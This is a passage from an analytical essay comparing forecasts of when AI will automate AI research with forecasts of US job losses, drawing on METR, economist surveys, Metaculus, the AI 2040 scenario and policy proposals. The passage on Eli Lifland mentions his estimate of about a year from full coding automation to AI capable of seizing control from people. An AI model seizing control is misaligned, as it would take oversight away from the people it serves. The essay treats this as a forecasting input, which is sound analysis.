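The mid-2028 date comes from extrapolating METR's 50 per cent time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubled every three months, the horizon would reach about 7,700 hours by June 2028, nearly four years of one person's work. If it doubled every five months, it would reach more than three months' work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about five weeks' work. The forecast therefore allows for some slowdown, but not for a return to the older trend. It also assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to real research,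 where checking the result is often harder.

The agreement on 2028 is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts are not fully independent. Clark helped write the September paper, as did Pachocki, whose employer set the March 2028 target. The dates also refer to different achievements. AI that could build a successor might not yet be doing the research, and AI that completes half of its months-long projects would still need someone to identify the failures. However, most research could be automated before all of it is, so the milestone that matters here might come before Kokotajlo's median.

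### Forecasts of job losses

In spring 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts this with Goldman Sachs's forecast that unemployment will rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public about several possible futures. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, economists gave a 61.4 per cent chance that progress would be at least moderate.

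Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, including five forecasters chosen for their track records.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for the United States | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Spring 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | None stated |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2025 | Unemployment about 0.5 points higher during the transition | None stated |
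| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Published March 2026 | 55% of adults in the labour force in 2050, down from 62% | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Metaculus | 2026, updated continuously | Employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below in 2030 and 4% below in 2035 | None, so recessions and new laws count too |

The forecasts use three different statistics, which are easier to compare as numbers of people. With November's labour force, unemployment of 10 per cent instead of 4 would mean about 10 million more people out of work. The economists attribute about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3 per cent over a decade, so a fall of 4 per cent by 2035 would leave about 11 million fewer jobs than projected.

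The lower end of Amodei's range therefore involves about as many jobs as the other two forecasts. They differ mainly in timing. Amodei expects the loss by 2030, the Metaculus forecasters expect it by 2035, and the economists expect it by 2050, but only if AI progress is rapid. At Amodei's upper figure of 20 per cent unemployment, about 27 million more people would be out of work, far more than in any other forecast in the table.

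One reason a Metaculus forecaster gives for expecting a delay is that employment of workers who developed and printed photographs took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had already made most of that work obsolete.

### Which forecasts can be combined

Subtracting a date for research automation from a date for job losses doesn't give the length of the gap between them. Kokotajlo's 2028 is a median across all the outcomes he considers possible, while the economists' 2050 figure applies only if AI has already become extremely capable. OpenAI's target can't be combined with either, because a company may set a target it is unlikely to meet.

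Even when forecasts of research automation and broad job loss are for the same date, they leave a wide range for the chance of the first happening without the second. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030 and a 20 per cent chance of broad job loss by then. If job loss happened only when AI had also taken over research, the chance of research automation without broad job loss would be 40 per cent. If the two never happened together, it would be 60 per cent. To narrow the range, forecasters would have to estimate how likely broad job loss is if AI research has been automated.

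The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues comes closest to forecasting how long the gap between research automation and job losses could last. In its rapid scenario, autonomous AI researchers can finish years of work in months or days, and AI outperforms clerical workers, paralegals and customer service agents at no greater cost than people. The economists, who were told to consider that firms might adopt AI slowly, expected it to eliminate only about 10 million jobs by 2050. This supports the version of the claim in which the gap lasts for years. However, the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so respondents had to guess how much it would improve over the next 20 years.

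The survey also found that economists' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how fast AI will improve. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) identifies a similar dispute over whether AI will create new jobs as quickly as it removes old ones. Proof that AI had taken over AI research would not settle that question.

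### "AI 2040: Plan A"

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, shows how research and employment might develop side by side. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives it at most a 20 per cent chance of happening. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence (AI better than the best people in every field) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The table combines Hamamoto's account with Kokotajlo's interview and the scenario's figures for 2027.

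| Year | AI research | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI makes research 1.2 times as fast | 62% of adults have jobs |
| 2029 | The US and China pause all new training runs | Companies keep selling existing models |
| 2030 | Research restarts slowly and in public; without a deal, AI would have fully automated it by now | |
| 2032 | Capabilities rise under international limits | AI and robots do about 20% of all work, measured by value; the economy grows by about 50% |
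| 2033 | | 52% of adults have jobs |
| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and governments pause further gains | AI and robots do about 85% of all work |
| 2036–2038 | The pause continues | 8% or 17% of adults have jobs |

The last employment figures conflict. Rodriguez and Cox give 8 per cent for 2036 to 2037, while Hamamoto gives 17 per cent for 2038. The project has revised the scenario since July 2026, which may explain the difference.

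In 2027, AI has sped up research only slightly, and most adults still have jobs. By 2033, two years before AI matches top experts in every field, the share with jobs has fallen by 10 percentage points, or about 28 million people at the current US population. The agreement holds research back while existing models spread through the economy, so the claimed order, in which research is automated before broad job loss, partly reverses.

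Some of the fall in employment comes from people choosing to quit rather than being replaced by AI. From 2032 the government pays every American adult a dividend from fees on computing power and robots, starting at $45,000 a year and reaching about $1 million by 2035. With that much money, many people would leave jobs they disliked, which would lower the share of adults with jobs just as displacement does.

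Research may also already be ahead of the scenario. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, well above the scenario's 1.2-fold for 2027, though the two measures aren't identical and Anthropic is only one company.

Eli Lifland and his co-authors think a race with few restrictions is more likely than Plan A. Lifland estimates that if that race began in early 2029, it would take about one year to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of seizing control from people. Under Plan A, he expects this to take about six years. One year is far too short for most firms to reorganise, so many people might still have their old jobs when AI became better than them at almost everything.

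### Two phases of automation

Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy, expects job losses in two phases. In the first, AI agents do particular tasks better than people but still need people to manage them. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* compares this phase to earlier waves of automation. Some workers lose their jobs, but lower prices bring in new customers, and displaced workers find other things to do.

Mass displacement begins once AI agents are autonomous enough to leave people nothing to do in the fields where agents work well, and general enough to leave displaced workers too few other fields to move to. A programmer who directs a team of agents still has a job. But if a company made up of agents can deliver the software without her, she has to do something else, perhaps analysing data or managing projects, until agents can do that too. She might still find work at a low enough wage, but if AI did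 an hour's worth of that work for $5, few employers would pay her much more than $5 an hour.

Leicht suspects about five years will separate the two phases. Agents would need expensive training for work that is hard to score, physical work would take longer, and political opposition would keep some people in jobs that no longer served much purpose. AI research could be automated entirely within the first phase, because agents could become autonomous in that one field without becoming good at everything else.

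The five-year estimate assumes that AI capabilities don't surge. If automated research sped up AI progress tenfold, training agents for other fields might take months instead of years, though political opposition and a shortage of robots could still slow job losses.

His account also makes present employment figures hard to interpret, because he would expect stable employment in 2026 whether or not mass displacement comes later. Transformer points out that even Amodei's forecast implies an early period in which AI mostly assists people and firms simply hire fewer beginners.

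### Pauses, regulation and limits on data centres

Governments could change whether research automation or job losses come first. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring safety measures before AI research continues, limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period, and preparing to pause particular research projects in data centres. Rules like these would slow research but let companies keep selling their existing models.

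For example, suppose AI would take over AI research in 2028 and cause broad job loss in 2032. If existing models were good enough to displace those workers, a three-year pause in research would delay the takeover of AI research to 2031 but leave the job losses in 2032, cutting the gap from four years to one. If the job losses depended on better models, the pause would delay both events and the gap would stay at four years. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change society about as much as the internet did, though over 20 years.

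Rules on the use of AI, by contrast, widen the gap between research automation and job losses. If a regulator requires a person to approve every loan or insurance claim, some jobs last longer while AI companies continue automating their research. A rule that keeps the most capable models from customers but lets their developers use them internally would widen the gap even more.

Limits on data centres would slow both research automation and job losses, because research and customers use the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. The number could be ten times higher or lower. That much AI labour would match about 12 per cent of the US labour force if all of it went to other jobs, leaving none for research.

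Kokotajlo has proposed requiring AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and 20 per cent for research. He would rather they automated other jobs first and their own last, but thinks they are doing the reverse. On the 20 million estimate, the rule would still leave OpenAI enough computing power for 4 million AI researchers, while only thousands of people do research at the leading AI companies now. The rule would probably slow research mainly by leaving fewer chips for experiments.
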